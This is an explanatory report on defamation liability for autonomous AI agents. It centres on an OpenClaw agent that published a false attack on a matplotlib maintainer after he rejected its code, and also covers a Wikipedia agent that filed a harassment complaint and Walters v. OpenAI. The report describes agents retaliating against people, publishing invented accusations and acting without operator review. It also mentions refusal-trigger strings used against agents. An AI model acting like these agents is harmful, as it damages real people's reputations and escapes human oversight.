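# Reputational attacks on named people by autonomous AI agents: liability and safeguards

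## Defamation law and AI agents: the basics

When an AI agent posts a false accusation about a named person on a public website without anyone reading it first, the person accused will want to know whom to hold responsible. An agent here is a language model connected to tools, memory and online accounts that takes many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. The question became practical in February 2026, when an agent published an attack on a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a Python plotting library.

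Defamation law protects reputation against false statements. Courts developed it for human speakers, but much of it applies easily to software because it concerns the text and its effect on readers. Fault is harder to apply because it depends on what a person knew, or should have checked, before publication.

### The elements of a claim

A defamation claim requires a false statement of fact about an identifiable person that is communicated to someone else and harms the person's reputation. In the United States, the claimant must also prove fault. In a hypothetical example of these elements, an agent that runs a blog about building projects in a small American town posts a false claim that Nora Falk, a structural engineer, forged the safety certificate for a new footbridge.

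The accusation is a statement of fact because evidence could prove it true or false. If the post had only called the footbridge hideous or Falk dull, that would have been opinion, and Falk would have no claim. Adding "in my opinion" to an accusation of forgery changes little, because the post still makes a factual claim. Whether a statement counts as factual also depends on context. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) compares different requests to a chatbot about a man called Brian Lee. If a user asks what crimes Lee has committed and the chatbot invents a robbery, the answer is probably a false factual assertion. If the user asks for a story about a robber named Brian Lee, the user knows the result is fiction, and it does not defame Lee. A user who forwards the story as true may be liable.

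The post meets the identification requirement by naming Falk, although "the engineer who certified the footbridge" would also be enough if readers could work out who that was. Shared names complicate identification. The law firm Haynes Boone gives a hypothetical example in which a reporter asks an AI tool about a college football player and the tool returns details of the arrest of another player with the same name. The arrest happened, but the statement is false about the player in the reporter's article.

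In defamation law, publication requires only that a statement reach at least one person other than its target, which is much less than the everyday word suggests. A private email is enough, as Henderson and colleagues point out, while a false search result that only the target sees is not. The post about Falk is published once a single neighbour reads it, and a neighbour who forwards it publishes it again.

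Fault is the blameworthy state of mind or carelessness that the claimant must prove, and in US law the standard depends on who the claimant is. A private person such as Falk usually has to show negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Accusing an engineer of forgery without checking the county's records might be negligent. Public officials and public figures have to show actual malice, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false, or seriously doubted it and published anyway. The term does not refer to spite. The same standard applies to a limited-purpose public figure, someone prominent in a particular controversy, for statements about that controversy. In 2025 a Georgia court classed a syndicated radio host as a limited-purpose public figure in a suit against OpenAI, according to Haynes Boone. If Falk had led a public campaign for the footbridge, a defendant would argue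 that she was one too.

The difference between these standards is large for agents. An operator who let a blog run unsupervised may well have been careless, but it is far harder to show that he doubted a sentence he had never seen.

The final element of a defamation claim is harm. Falk, for example, might lose a contract or find that colleagues avoid her. US courts often presume harm when a statement accuses someone of a crime or professional dishonesty, but the defendant can rebut that presumption, and evidence of actual loss makes the case much stronger. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, alleges that customers left after they saw a false AI-generated statement online about a lawsuit against the company.

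### England and Germany

Binns and Edwards (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, describe English libel as strict liability, meaning that the claimant need not prove that the publisher meant harm or was careless. Anyone who repeats a libel is in principle as responsible as its author. Falk would therefore have an easier start in London than in Georgia. She would still have to show, under the Defamation Act 2013, that the post caused or was likely to cause serious harm to her reputation, and the defendant could win by proving the accusation true. English law also has a defence for innocent disseminators, so reasonable care still matters for people who merely distribute someone else's words.

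German civil law protects reputation as part of a wider right of personality. Binns and Edwards report that German courts held that Google's autocomplete suggestions could infringe this right, despite Google's argument that they only reflected what users had typed. A German claimant can generally obtain an order to stop the infringement without proving fault, but damages require fault. Across Europe, a target may also use data protection law to demand that a company correct or erase inaccurate personal data. Binns and Edwards think this may offer more meaningful protection than libel law, which concentrates on damages and does little to prevent the next false output.

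### Wrongs that can accompany defamation

The same episode can involve several other legal wrongs, none of which requires a false statement. Their definitions vary by jurisdiction, so what follows is only an outline.

Harassment is repeated, unwanted conduct that alarms or distresses someone. An agent that sent Falk forty messages a day about the footbridge could harass her even if every message were accurate. Disclosure of private facts covers true information, such as Falk's medical history, that is of no legitimate public concern and whose exposure would be highly offensive to a reasonable person. Truth is no defence to this claim, although it is a complete defence to defamation. Blackmail is a threat to reveal something damaging unless the victim pays or complies. The threat itself is the offence, so the offence can be complete even if the agent publishes nothing.

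### How an OpenClaw agent works

OpenClaw is an open-source program that turns a language model into a personal assistant that users reach through chat services such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Discord. Its use has grown explosively since its release in November 2025, according to *Case Study* (2026) by IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator. The operator chooses a model made by another developer, and OpenClaw sends it text and carries out the actions it returns. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a live laboratory study in which twenty researchers probed six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. Some of the agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus, and others used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5.

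OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists the plain text files, kept in one folder, that largely distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another. The persona file, SOUL.md, describes the agent's character, tone and boundaries. AGENTS.md contains operating instructions, MEMORY.md keeps lasting facts and decisions, and dated files serve as a daily log. The program loads the persona and the instructions at the start of every session, so the model resumes the same role even though it retains nothing from earlier sessions.

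The agent can edit all of these files, including its own instructions, so the instructions it follows may no longer be the ones its operator wrote. The default persona file, OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, includes the line "This file is yours to evolve" and an instruction to tell the user about any change. OpenClaw also publishes a prompt that operators can use to have the agent rewrite the file and give itself strong opinions.

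Unlike an ordinary chatbot, an OpenClaw agent can start work without a message from anyone, because a scheduler prompts the model at set times. In early 2026 the main mechanism was the "heartbeat", which by default prompted the model every thirty minutes to go through a checklist and handle anything that needed attention. The developers have since turned heartbeats into ordinary scheduled jobs, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, but the standard setup still creates a "Proactive check" that normally runs every thirty minutes. Incoming emails and signals from other services can also trigger a run, according to OpenClaw's *Automation*. An operator can also give the agent what OpenClaw's *Standing orders* calls "permanent operating authority" over a defined programme of work, such as a weekly report, so that it doesn't need a new request each time.

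An agent needs tools and accounts to act on the world. Shapira and colleagues gave their agents email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and unrestricted use of the command line. One version of OpenClaw's default instructions lets the agent freely send posts that the user asked for, but requires it to ask before taking public actions that the user did not request. Another version puts all emails, tweets and public posts under "ask first". Under the first version, a standing order to run a blog could count as a request for every post on it. Both versions are text instructions, which a model may fail to follow. A review gate, a point at which the agent must stop and get approval before it acts, is more reliable if separate software enforces it. OpenClaw allows this through plugins that intercept the agent's use of its tools.

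The post about Falk therefore needs no human involvement after the initial setup. The scheduler starts a run at two in the morning. The model receives its persona file, instructions and notes, searches the web for news of the footbridge, and drafts a post. Language models generate text by predicting plausible continuations, and they can invent details when they have little information about a person. Henderson and colleagues found that an older version of ChatGPT produced a false claim of legal wrongdoing about Lemley, a law professor, perhaps because he had written academic articles on that area of law. The agent then publishes the draft on its blog and may record the forgery in its memory file, where a later session can treat it as an established fact.

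It is less clear how often agents act this independently. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied rarely used their scheduling features to pursue goals, and tended to ask their operators for detailed instructions even after being told to act autonomously. Scheduled tasks often failed to run, and the agents needed a lot of human help to open an email account. Some of these problems came from bugs that a later version of OpenClaw addressed, and models have improved since February 2026. Still, an operator's claim that "the agent did it by itself" should be checked against the interaction log, the timestamped record of instructions, outputs, tool use and approvals. OpenClaw stores session transcripts, so at least part of that record should exist on the machine where the agent ran.

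### A chatbot's answer, a search summary and an agent's post

How far a false statement spreads depends on where it appears. In a chatbot conversation, only the user who asked the question reads the answer, unless a person passes it on. That user has usually seen a warning that the software makes mistakes. Henderson and colleagues doubt that such a warning would defeat a defamation claim except in very specific circumstances, since many users dismiss it as boilerplate. It does still give the user a reason to check the answer.

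A search engine that includes AI-generated summaries in its results shows similar text to anyone who enters a similar query. These readers did not set out to consult a chatbot. Wolf River Electric's complaint concerns this kind of text, which its customers could see when looking up the company.

An agent that posts to the open web can generate both the topic and the text of a post about Falk without anyone having asked about Falk. The post goes up under an account name that may look like a person's, perhaps with no notice that software wrote it. Readers treat it as they would any blog post, and search engines can index it. A chatbot's user reads the accusation and chooses whether to repeat it before the public sees it, but the agent's post is published without that step.

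### The parties

Falk has several possible defendants, and each controls something different.

| Party | Who it is | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person or organisation that sets up the agent and gives it goals | Instructions, accounts, permissions and the off switch |
| Model developer | The company or group that trains the language model | The model's general behaviour, including what it refuses to write |
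| Maker of the agent software | Whoever builds the program around the model, such as OpenClaw | Default files, scheduling and approval features |
| Host | The website or service on which the text appears | Whether the post stays up |
| Target | The named person the text is about, here Falk | Nothing before the post appears |

The agent is not on the list of defendants because, as Henderson and colleagues note, it is not a person, has no money and cannot be sued. One company may fill several of these roles, for instance by training a model and selling the agent built on it. Any outsider who can send an agent messages may also affect what it does.

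The party most directly responsible for a defamatory statement may be hard to sue or unable to pay damages. Binns and Edwards point out that the owners of a clickbait website that published an apparently machine-generated quotation may be abroad, hard to identify and without assets. Much the same could be true of the operator of a pseudonymous agent. The claimant will then consider suing the model developer or the host, though a US statute usually decides whether the host is liable.

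### Section 230

Section 230 of the U.S. Code's title on communications, *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, has provided since 1996 that no "provider or user of an interactive computer service" may "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". Almost any website with multiple users counts as an interactive computer service. An information content provider is any person or entity "responsible, in whole or in part," for creating or developing the information.

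Before Section 230, according to the free-speech organisation FIRE, even a service that did not moderate its users' posts could face liability once somebody had notified it of a problem, so it had to choose quickly between removing the post and risking a lawsuit. Under Section 230, the platform that hosts the blog has a strong defence against Falk even if it ignores her complaint, provided that it contributed nothing to the text. Under European law, by contrast, hosts keep their protection only if they act promptly once they know about the unlawful content.

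Whether Section 230 protects a model developer depends largely on the words "in whole or in part". A company whose model composed the accusation looks at least partly responsible for creating it. Henderson and colleagues therefore expect that Section 230 will often not cover text that a model newly generates, although it would cover simple quotation of someone else's page. Developers can argue that the statute's definition of protected services includes providers of tools that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". US Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during oral argument in a 2023 case that a program that generates poetry or polemics goes beyond those activities.

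Section 230 also does not affect federal criminal law, so no defendant can use it as a defense to a federal charge of blackmail or stalking.

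## How an AI agent attacked a software maintainer in February 2026

On 11 February 2026, an AI agent attacked the reputation of Scott Shambaugh, an engineer and one of the volunteer maintainers who review proposed changes to matplotlib. It is the best documented attack by an AI agent on a named person's reputation. The agent ran on OpenClaw under the name MJ Rathbun and used the account crabby-rathbun on GitHub, where matplotlib is developed.

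Most of the evidence comes from the agent's public posts and from *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a series of four posts that Shambaugh wrote on his blog, The Shamblog, over the following days. Shambaugh had records of the agent's activity on GitHub but not its interaction log, so the only evidence of the exchanges between the agent and its operator is what each of them later wrote.

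### The rejected code

Matplotlib has about 130 million downloads a month. Its volunteers had received a surge of low-quality submissions made with AI coding tools, so the project required any new code to involve a human who could show that they understood the change. At first, these submissions came from people pasting in AI output. Shambaugh wrote that fully autonomous agents had begun to appear only in the previous few weeks, and that the release of OpenClaw had sped this up.

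Shambaugh had noticed that matplotlib could run slightly faster if it combined arrays of numbers in a different way. He wrote this up as a "good first issue", a small task that the project sets aside for new contributors. In the second post of his series, he explains that describing the task and measuring the speedup took him longer than changing the code would have. The project accepts this extra work because newcomers learn from the task and may stay, and that benefit is lost if an agent does it.

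The agent took up the task anyway. It edited three files and opened a pull request, a proposal to add code to a project. It reported that its change cut the operation's time from 20.63 microseconds to 13.18, or by 36%. Shambaugh closed the request, commenting that the contributor's own website identified it as an OpenClaw agent and that the issue was for human contributors. DeepakNess reproduces the comment in *OpenClaw bot shames a matplotlib maintainer*.

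He regarded this as routine. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worthwhile, so they would not have merged the code no matter who had written it.

### The attack and the apology

About thirty minutes after Shambaugh closed the request, the agent commented on it with a link to a blog post about him. The comment accused him of gatekeeping and told him to "Judge the code, not the coder" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*).

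In a second post, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), the agent described how it had produced the first. It had used GitHub's command-line tool to look up Shambaugh's profile and everything he had submitted to matplotlib. It found at least seven accepted performance improvements, including a 25% speedup, and presented them as proof of hypocrisy. It then uploaded the post to GitHub Pages, a service that turns files into a public website, and commented on the closed request. The first comment contained a wrong address, so the agent deleted it and posted another. According to Shambaugh, the agent had also searched the wider internet for personal information about him and used some of it in the first post.

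The attack ran to about 1,100 words and had Shambaugh's full name in its title. Its main claim, that he had closed the request because he was insecure and felt threatened by AI, was false. He had applied a project rule to a task meant for newcomers, and had said in his comment that the issue was for people. The agent quoted those words in its second post. Shambaugh reported that the attack presented invented details as fact. The agent mixed these with his real record of contributions, which any reader could look up, and this probably made the rest easier to believe.

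*Two Hours of War* listed the attack under the heading "Counterattack". Its lessons included "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". Its next steps included watching for a response from Shambaugh and documenting future incidents to build a case for the rights of AI contributors. A language model's description of its own actions can be wrong, but the comment and the blog post were both public.

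In a third post, also dated 11 February, the agent apologised, writing that it had "crossed a line" and that its response had been "personal and unfair". The text survives in Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*. The agent gave the correct reason for the closure, that the issue was for new human contributors, and promised to read project policies before contributing again. It left the first post online with the full accusation.

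### The agent's continued activity

After the apology, the agent kept submitting code to other projects and blogging about the results. With help from a reader, Robert Lehmann, Shambaugh collected the account's GitHub activity and found that it had continued at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. According to The Shamblog, this stretch lasted 59 hours, and the attack came about eight hours in.

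In a later comment, the agent wrote that its operator had told it to work things out with maintainers and not to waste tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) on arguing. It said this instruction came only after the matplotlib incident. Shambaugh advised against relying on the comment, which he thought was confused because it also implied that the agent had deployed itself. He asked anyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs, and offered to let the operator reply anonymously.

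### What the operator said

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. Shambaugh published long extracts from the operator's statement in the last of his posts on The Shamblog. The operator described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. The agent had its own accounts and ran on a sandboxed virtual machine, which kept it apart from the operator's own data. The operator switched it between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did.

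By this account, the operator had told the agent to find bugs in science-related projects, fix them and open pull requests. The agent was to schedule its own reminders to check for mentions of its account and respond to issues. It was also to run a website and write frequent blog posts about its work, because the operator preferred reading a blog to receiving messages. The operator's messages were mostly five to ten words long. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its code, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me".

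The operator denied telling the agent to attack Shambaugh's GitHub profile and denied reading the post before it went up. Between these denials, the operator wrote, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The context suggests that the operator left out a "not", but the sentence as posted is an admission. The operator also said that when the agent passed on the negative feedback that followed its comment, their only reply was "you should act more professional".

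Even if the operator's statement is entirely true, the operator knew the agent was in trouble over a blog post and could have shut it down, but replied in five words and left it running. The statement did not explain why the operator let it run for six days.

Nobody can check the statement while its writer remains anonymous, and the writer had an obvious reason to play down their part. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, under a persona file that made a quarrel more likely. He gave a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. Willison also thought an OpenClaw agent could have done this unprompted, but pointed out that an operator could easily have told it to.

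Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep the account's pages as a public record. The account then stopped posting.

### The harm Shambaugh feared

Shambaugh wrote that he could handle a blog post, but was more worried about people who would find it without knowing the background. Someone who searched for his name would probably be confused, but might ask him about it or click through to the discussion on GitHub, while software might do neither. He imagined a human resources department asking ChatGPT to review his next job application, and the chatbot finding the post and reporting that he was a prejudiced hypocrite.

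No one has reported a hiring tool doing this to Shambaugh. When he asked several chatbots to research the episode, they often broke off the conversation, which he attributed to the companies' safety filters. Two readers commented on his blog that the cause might instead be a string of characters that makes Anthropic's Claude refuse to continue, which people had left in messages all over the agent's GitHub pages. If they were right, the refusals are weak evidence of how a hiring tool would treat the same accusation on an ordinary website.

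There is better evidence that the post misled people. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw across the internet sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog and less often where readers had started from his account or the full GitHub discussion. The estimate is informal and comes from the person under attack, but one would expect this pattern when readers see an accusation without its context, since checking the claims took far more effort than reading them.

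The attack seems to have done little damage to Shambaugh himself. In *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, a 9 March interview with Weiss, he said the attack had not bothered him personally. When asked whether he had suffered damages, he named none and said he did not consider the post libellous.

### Why he was able to respond

Shambaugh told Weiss that he "totally got lucky". The agent's website identified it as an agent, and its prose did not read like a person's. He knew at once that he was probably not dealing with an obsessive stranger who might come looking for him, so he was never afraid. Someone who thought a hostile person had written the same 1,100 words might reasonably have called the police.

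The maintainer's earlier preparations also helped, although he had not made them with this kind of attack in mind. He had experimented with a coding agent on his own computer and had been following the spread of OpenClaw. He had also removed his personal information from online data brokers, frozen his credit reports and thought about what he posted under his real name, which left less for an agent to find. He had the time and skill to spend hours on a reply that same day, and he published it on 12 February, before the agent's version could become established as the only one. He wrote that "the next thousand people won't be ready," and most people who find a false accusation about themselves online have few of these advantages.

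### The invented quotations in Ars Technica

On Friday 13 February, the technology news site Ars Technica published an article about the attack. The article included quotations attributed to Shambaugh's blog that did not appear there. Shambaugh had never spoken to the site, and he pointed out the error in his second post.

The invented quotes were bland and accused nobody. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reproduces one in which the maintainer supposedly said that the boundary between human intent and machine output would grow harder to trace. But the quotes attributed to him things he hadn't said while he was trying to correct a false account of himself.

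Shambaugh's blog blocks AI tools from reading it, and he guessed that a chatbot had failed to open the page and made up plausible quotations instead. One of the article's two authors said on the social network Bluesky that he had been ill and rushing to finish, and had accidentally used ChatGPT's paraphrase of the blog in place of Shambaugh's words. He took responsibility for the mistake and said he and his co-author had written the rest of the article themselves.

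The site pulled the article the same day. On 15 February Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) acknowledged that an AI tool had fabricated the quotations and called this "a serious failure of our standards". The editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, wrote that a review of recent work had found no other cases and that the site had apologised to Shambaugh. The retraction notice on the article gave only the explanation that the story "did not meet our standards", according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373*. Shambaugh asked the site to give the specific reason, because readers might otherwise conclude that the attack itself had never happened.

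In both episodes a language model generated false material about Shambaugh, and it went online unchecked. But with the article, he knew whom to complain to. Ars Technica is a named publisher with an editor, a written AI policy and readers whose trust it needs, and its statement drew more than 1,300 comments. Within about two days, it had withdrawn the story, admitted the cause and apologised. Shambaugh saw this as the system working, although it depended on his noticing the quotations.

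The agent apologised even faster, but no identifiable person staked their reputation on it. The person who could have removed the post did not, and stayed silent for most of a week.

### Other cases up to December 2026

Few comparable incidents seem to have become public since. An article in *Fast Company*, archived by Longterm Wiki, suggested that the Rathbun post might be the first documented case of an AI publicly shaming a person in retaliation. Earlier, in December 2025, agents from a project called AI Village sent prominent open-source developers unwanted emails as "acts of kindness", but Willison points out that these agents were not attacking anyone's reputation to get their way.

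The most similar case took place on Wikipedia in March 2026. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes an account of that name that began writing articles on AI safety and forecasting. Volunteers flagged its work as AI-generated on 6 March, and the account then confirmed it was an agent built with Claude and OpenClaw. One editor posted a string designed to make Claude refuse to continue. The agent went quiet, and another editor blocked it.

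Several days later, the editor who had blocked the agent asked what its purpose had been. The agent replied at length and volunteered the full name of its supposed operator. An editor tried the string again, but it had no effect. The agent responded with a formal complaint on its talk page, accusing the editor of incivility and harassment and asking others to pursue the matter on its behalf. Wikipedia then stopped it from editing that page too, so it posted on its own blog. It called the block fair but portrayed the editors who had questioned it as hostile, and it didn't mention its complaint.

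This was milder than the attack on Shambaugh. Part of the complaint was that the editor had used the string, which was true, and the dispute was over whether that counted as harassment.

The evidence that the agent acted alone is also weaker. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia's AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026), citing 404 Media, reports that the operator had told it to contribute to articles it found interesting, a broad instruction that didn't mention complaints. But the editor whom the agent had accused searched its code on GitHub and found signs that the operator had changed it between the two uses of the string. If so, a person was working on the agent during the quarrel. Some Wikipedia editors doubted that it was a bot at all, and Tom's Guide's *'I'm being censored'* warns against reading the episode as an AI arguing its own case. An agent probably wrote the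 complaint and the blog posts, but it is unclear how much a person steered it.

There is even less evidence here of harassment that a person directed from the start. An anonymous commenter on Shambaugh's blog described deleting a social media page after some 300 bots flooded it with insults, and blamed a stalker who had supplied the bots with personal information. The commenter did not name any software. Even if the account is accurate, it describes a person using bots to harass someone, which people could do well before OpenClaw existed.

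The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, offers some evidence that there were few comparable cases. As of June 2026, its entry on the Rathbun case was based on six reports, four of them Shambaugh's own posts, and its editors had linked only one similar incident, the Ars Technica retraction. The site's automatic text matching added three more, including the 2016 theft of cryptocurrency known as the DAO hack, but none of the three involved an agent attacking anyone's reputation.

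On 14 November 2026, J. Nathan Matias, a researcher who studies online communities, asked on the social network Mastodon for examples of AI agents used for harassment and intimidation, and whether anyone was collecting them (Matias, 2026). He expected both deliberate and unintended harassment to become more common. He linked to only one example, Shambaugh's first post, published nine months earlier.

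The shortage of known cases is weak evidence that attacks are rare. Shambaugh knew his attacker was an AI agent because it identified itself as one, and he chose to make the episode public even though that meant giving up some privacy. Someone attacked by an agent that posts under an ordinary human name may never learn that software wrote the accusation, and so would have no reason to report it as an AI incident.

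## Two readings of existing defamation law

Shambaugh did not consider the post about him libellous, so the matplotlib episode never tested how defamation law applies to an agent. Lawyers have had to argue by analogy with chatbots instead. Some who think current law is adequate argue that a company is liable for its system's false accusations on the same terms as a newspaper, even though no person wrote them. Others who think the law is adequate argue that a developer that warns its users and works to reduce errors should rarely be liable.

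Both sides accept that a claimant must prove fault, and neither would make a developer pay for every false statement. They disagree about whether a warning changes what a statement means to its reader, and about how much a developer must know to be at fault.

### Liability without a human author

The fullest case for treating developers like newspapers is *Large Libel Models* (2023), an article by Eugene Volokh, a law professor who specialises in free speech. He also published much of the draft on his blog. One instalment, *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, begins by arguing that the First Amendment should protect AI output as fully as it protects the New York Times, because the developer is trying to give reliable answers and readers benefit from them.

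But the New York Times can still lose a libel case. By the same reasoning, a developer could be liable if the claimant proved the degree of fault required in a newspaper case. Volokh thinks the Constitution might allow strict liability on matters of purely private concern, but almost every state requires negligence.

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) restates the argument on the basis that courts have always asked whether the defendant published the statement, or continued to publish it, with the required degree of fault, and have never required the defendant to have written it. Dickinson cites a 1983 Georgia case about a telephone directory that misprinted a car repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". Libel law treats such an error the same way whether it comes from a person's slip or from a badly designed or carelessly run machine.

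Dickinson finds two ways for a claimant to hold the developer of a language model liable. The claimant can show that the false statement resulted from a defective design, an approach borrowed from product liability, or that the developer learned of the statement, had a chance to correct it and kept publishing it.

Dickinson expects AI developers to face libel suits, but his article opposes laws written for particular technologies. Much of it concerns past mistakes of this kind, such as the early elevator statutes that regulated operators' ages and working hours. He wants judges to apply old principles to new facts. He also accepts that with some AI systems nobody will be able to trace the harm to a particular flaw, and that one option in those cases is to leave the victim uncompensated.

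### Continued publication after notice

Volokh thinks a developer is very unlikely to know, while designing a model, that it will accuse a particular person of something. The developer finds out when that person complains. In Volokh's example, a chatbot invented a federal prosecution of a man he calls R.R. and attributed made-up quotations to real publications. If R.R. reports this, an employee can search for the quotations and see that they do not exist.

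The developer can then add a filter that checks the model's output against a list of assertions known to be false and removes any match before the user sees it. This does not require retraining the model. If the developer does nothing and the chatbot gives the next user the same story, Volokh would treat that as a knowing or reckless falsehood. He compares the developer to a reporter who hears a denial and prints the story without looking into it. In a case where nobody at a newspaper had listened to tapes that might have cleared the claimant, the US Supreme Court held that deliberately avoiding the truth can amount to actual malice.

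A filter of this kind would miss some rewordings and block some accurate sentences. Volokh asks only that developers take reasonable steps, which he thinks should be enough to avoid liability for knowing defamation. He would not require them to investigate every dispute. If the program accurately reports an allegation from a credible source and the person accused says the source is wrong, he is inclined to think the developer should not have to get involved. He is less sympathetic to claims that filtering is impossible, since developers advertise models that score near the 90th percentile on the bar exam.

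Volokh argues that developers can be liable for defamatory output even though no employee wrote it, just as booksellers can be liable for books they didn't write. A bookseller is liable for continuing to sell a book after learning that it contains a specific libel, and most courts apply the same rule to a property owner who leaves a defamatory notice on a wall. He thinks developers should be at least as liable as booksellers, since they built the program that produces the text.

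The law firm Quinn Emanuel argues in *Defamation in the AI Era* that courts normally measure fault at the time of publication, so a later complaint cannot make an earlier statement culpable. That seems right for a single past answer. But a chatbot's answer to the next user is a new publication made after the complaint. Robby Starbuck's suit against Google, for example, relies on complaints he says he made over two years.

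A web page is less straightforward because it goes up once and stays there. Volokh dealt with this in an earlier article. As Dickinson summarises it, someone who learns that their own online statement is false and defamatory has a duty to remove or correct it. That duty would make an email to the operator very important for Nora Falk, the engineer in the hypothetical footbridge case. He may never have read the accusation of forgery, but once he has her complaint and the county's records, he knows it is false and can delete it. The same email to the model developer would achieve less because the developer has no control over the blog, though it might stop its model from repeating the accusation.

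### Walters v. OpenAI

The main US judgment on these questions came in what was apparently the first lawsuit over defamatory chatbot output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). Frederick Riehl edited AmmoLand.com, a news site about gun rights, and sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation. On 3 May 2023 the foundation sued Washington state's attorney general, Robert Ferguson, and Riehl received a press release with a link to the complaint.

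OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) recounts what happened next, prompt by prompt. Riehl first pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately. He then started a new conversation and asked for a list of the accusations, giving only the complaint's web address. ChatGPT replied, correctly, that it could not access the internet or read documents. Riehl entered the address again with no other text. This time ChatGPT said it had reviewed the document, and described a lawsuit accusing the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer, whom it did not name, of embezzlement. Riehl then asked "can you read this" and gave the address once more. ChatGPT answered yes and named the defendant as Mark Walters.

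Walters hosted two nationally syndicated radio shows about gun rights and had been friends with Riehl for more than ten years. He had never been the foundation's treasurer, and the lawsuit had nothing to do with him. ChatGPT then produced a paragraph about his supposed role and, according to *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025), the full text of a complaint in a nonexistent case, Gottlieb v. Walters. The fabrications included personal spending of the foundation's money and doctored bank statements.

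Riehl looked up the case number and found that it belonged to an unrelated case. He searched for news of the accusation and found none. He then called Alan Gottlieb, who ran the foundation and was supposedly suing Walters, and Gottlieb told him that none of it had happened. When Riehl challenged ChatGPT, it generated a reply saying that the document appeared to be a genuine complaint. Riehl did not publish the story. The next day he and Walters each entered the same prompts and could not reproduce the error.

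Walters sued OpenAI on 5 June 2023. In January 2024 the court let the case proceed, giving no reasons in its *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* (2024). On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case before trial when the facts that matter are not in genuine dispute. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, her three grounds were meaning, fault and damages, any one of which would have been enough to defeat the claim.

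**Meaning.** Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as stating "actual facts" about Walters. Quinn Emanuel identifies the circumstances she relied on: ChatGPT had said it could not open the link, OpenAI's terms of use warned of inaccurate output, and Riehl had the real complaint to check against and established within about ninety minutes that the story was untrue. Riehl also knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional responses", in the words of the order, quoted in Goldman (2025), *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*.

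It is less clear that Riehl disbelieved the story from the start. Walters quoted him testifying that the output was "very convincing" and that he was "clearly suspecting Mark Walters" at one point. Riehl also said he did not know the statements were false until he spoke to Gottlieb. OpenAI replied that he had at most suspected some other lawsuit, which no reasonable user would have inferred from the output. A court deciding a motion for summary judgment is supposed to view the facts in favour of the party opposing it, so this evidence deserved some weight. Cason answered that the reasonable reader has time for reflection. That is a fair standard for a journalist who has the real complaint, but a customer choosing between two contractors might reject one of them long before ninety minutes had passed.

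Two years before the judgment, Volokh argued that warnings like these should not defeat a libel claim. A newspaper cannot escape liability by printing a front-page notice that some of its stories may be wrong, and someone who repeats a rumour can be liable even if he says he does not believe it. Users who accept a chatbot's terms may give up some of their own rights, but not those of the person accused. Volokh accepts that labelling the output as fiction might defeat a claim, but developers do not do this because they sell their products as generally reliable.

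Walters's lawyer made much the same argument, comparing ChatGPT to a neighbourhood gossip who starts each story by saying it may not be true. OpenAI had cited cases in which cautious wording defeated a claim. Walters answered that in those cases the caution was part of the statement itself, as in a prediction that an audit "should prove" fraud. ChatGPT had accused him outright, he said, and OpenAI had put a general warning elsewhere on the screen. This is a good distinction, although according to OpenAI at least one of those cases also involved a general disclaimer about accuracy.

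**Fault.** Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it invented things. Judge Cason rejected this argument because it would amount to strict liability, making a developer liable for every mistake however much care it had taken. Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he had none. OpenAI's expert, Jules White, testified that all the major models made such errors and that the company had gone to great lengths to reduce them. Walters offered no expert to rebut him.

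Goldman criticizes the lawsuit but still sees a problem with judging OpenAI by industry practice, since a company of its size more or less sets that practice. In ordinary negligence cases, custom is relevant but not decisive. Dickinson quotes a 1932 opinion in which Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may have been too slow to adopt available precautions. In defamation cases, Georgia courts give more weight to the profession's own standards, at least according to OpenAI, and normally expect an expert to explain them. A claimant with an expert might therefore do better than Walters did.

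Cason also held that Walters was at least a limited-purpose public figure and so had to prove actual malice. Walters said his radio programme reached 1.2 million people in each fifteen-minute segment. Cason was not persuaded by his argument that there was no public controversy about embezzlement at the foundation until ChatGPT fabricated one, and that a defendant should not be able to turn someone into a public figure that way.

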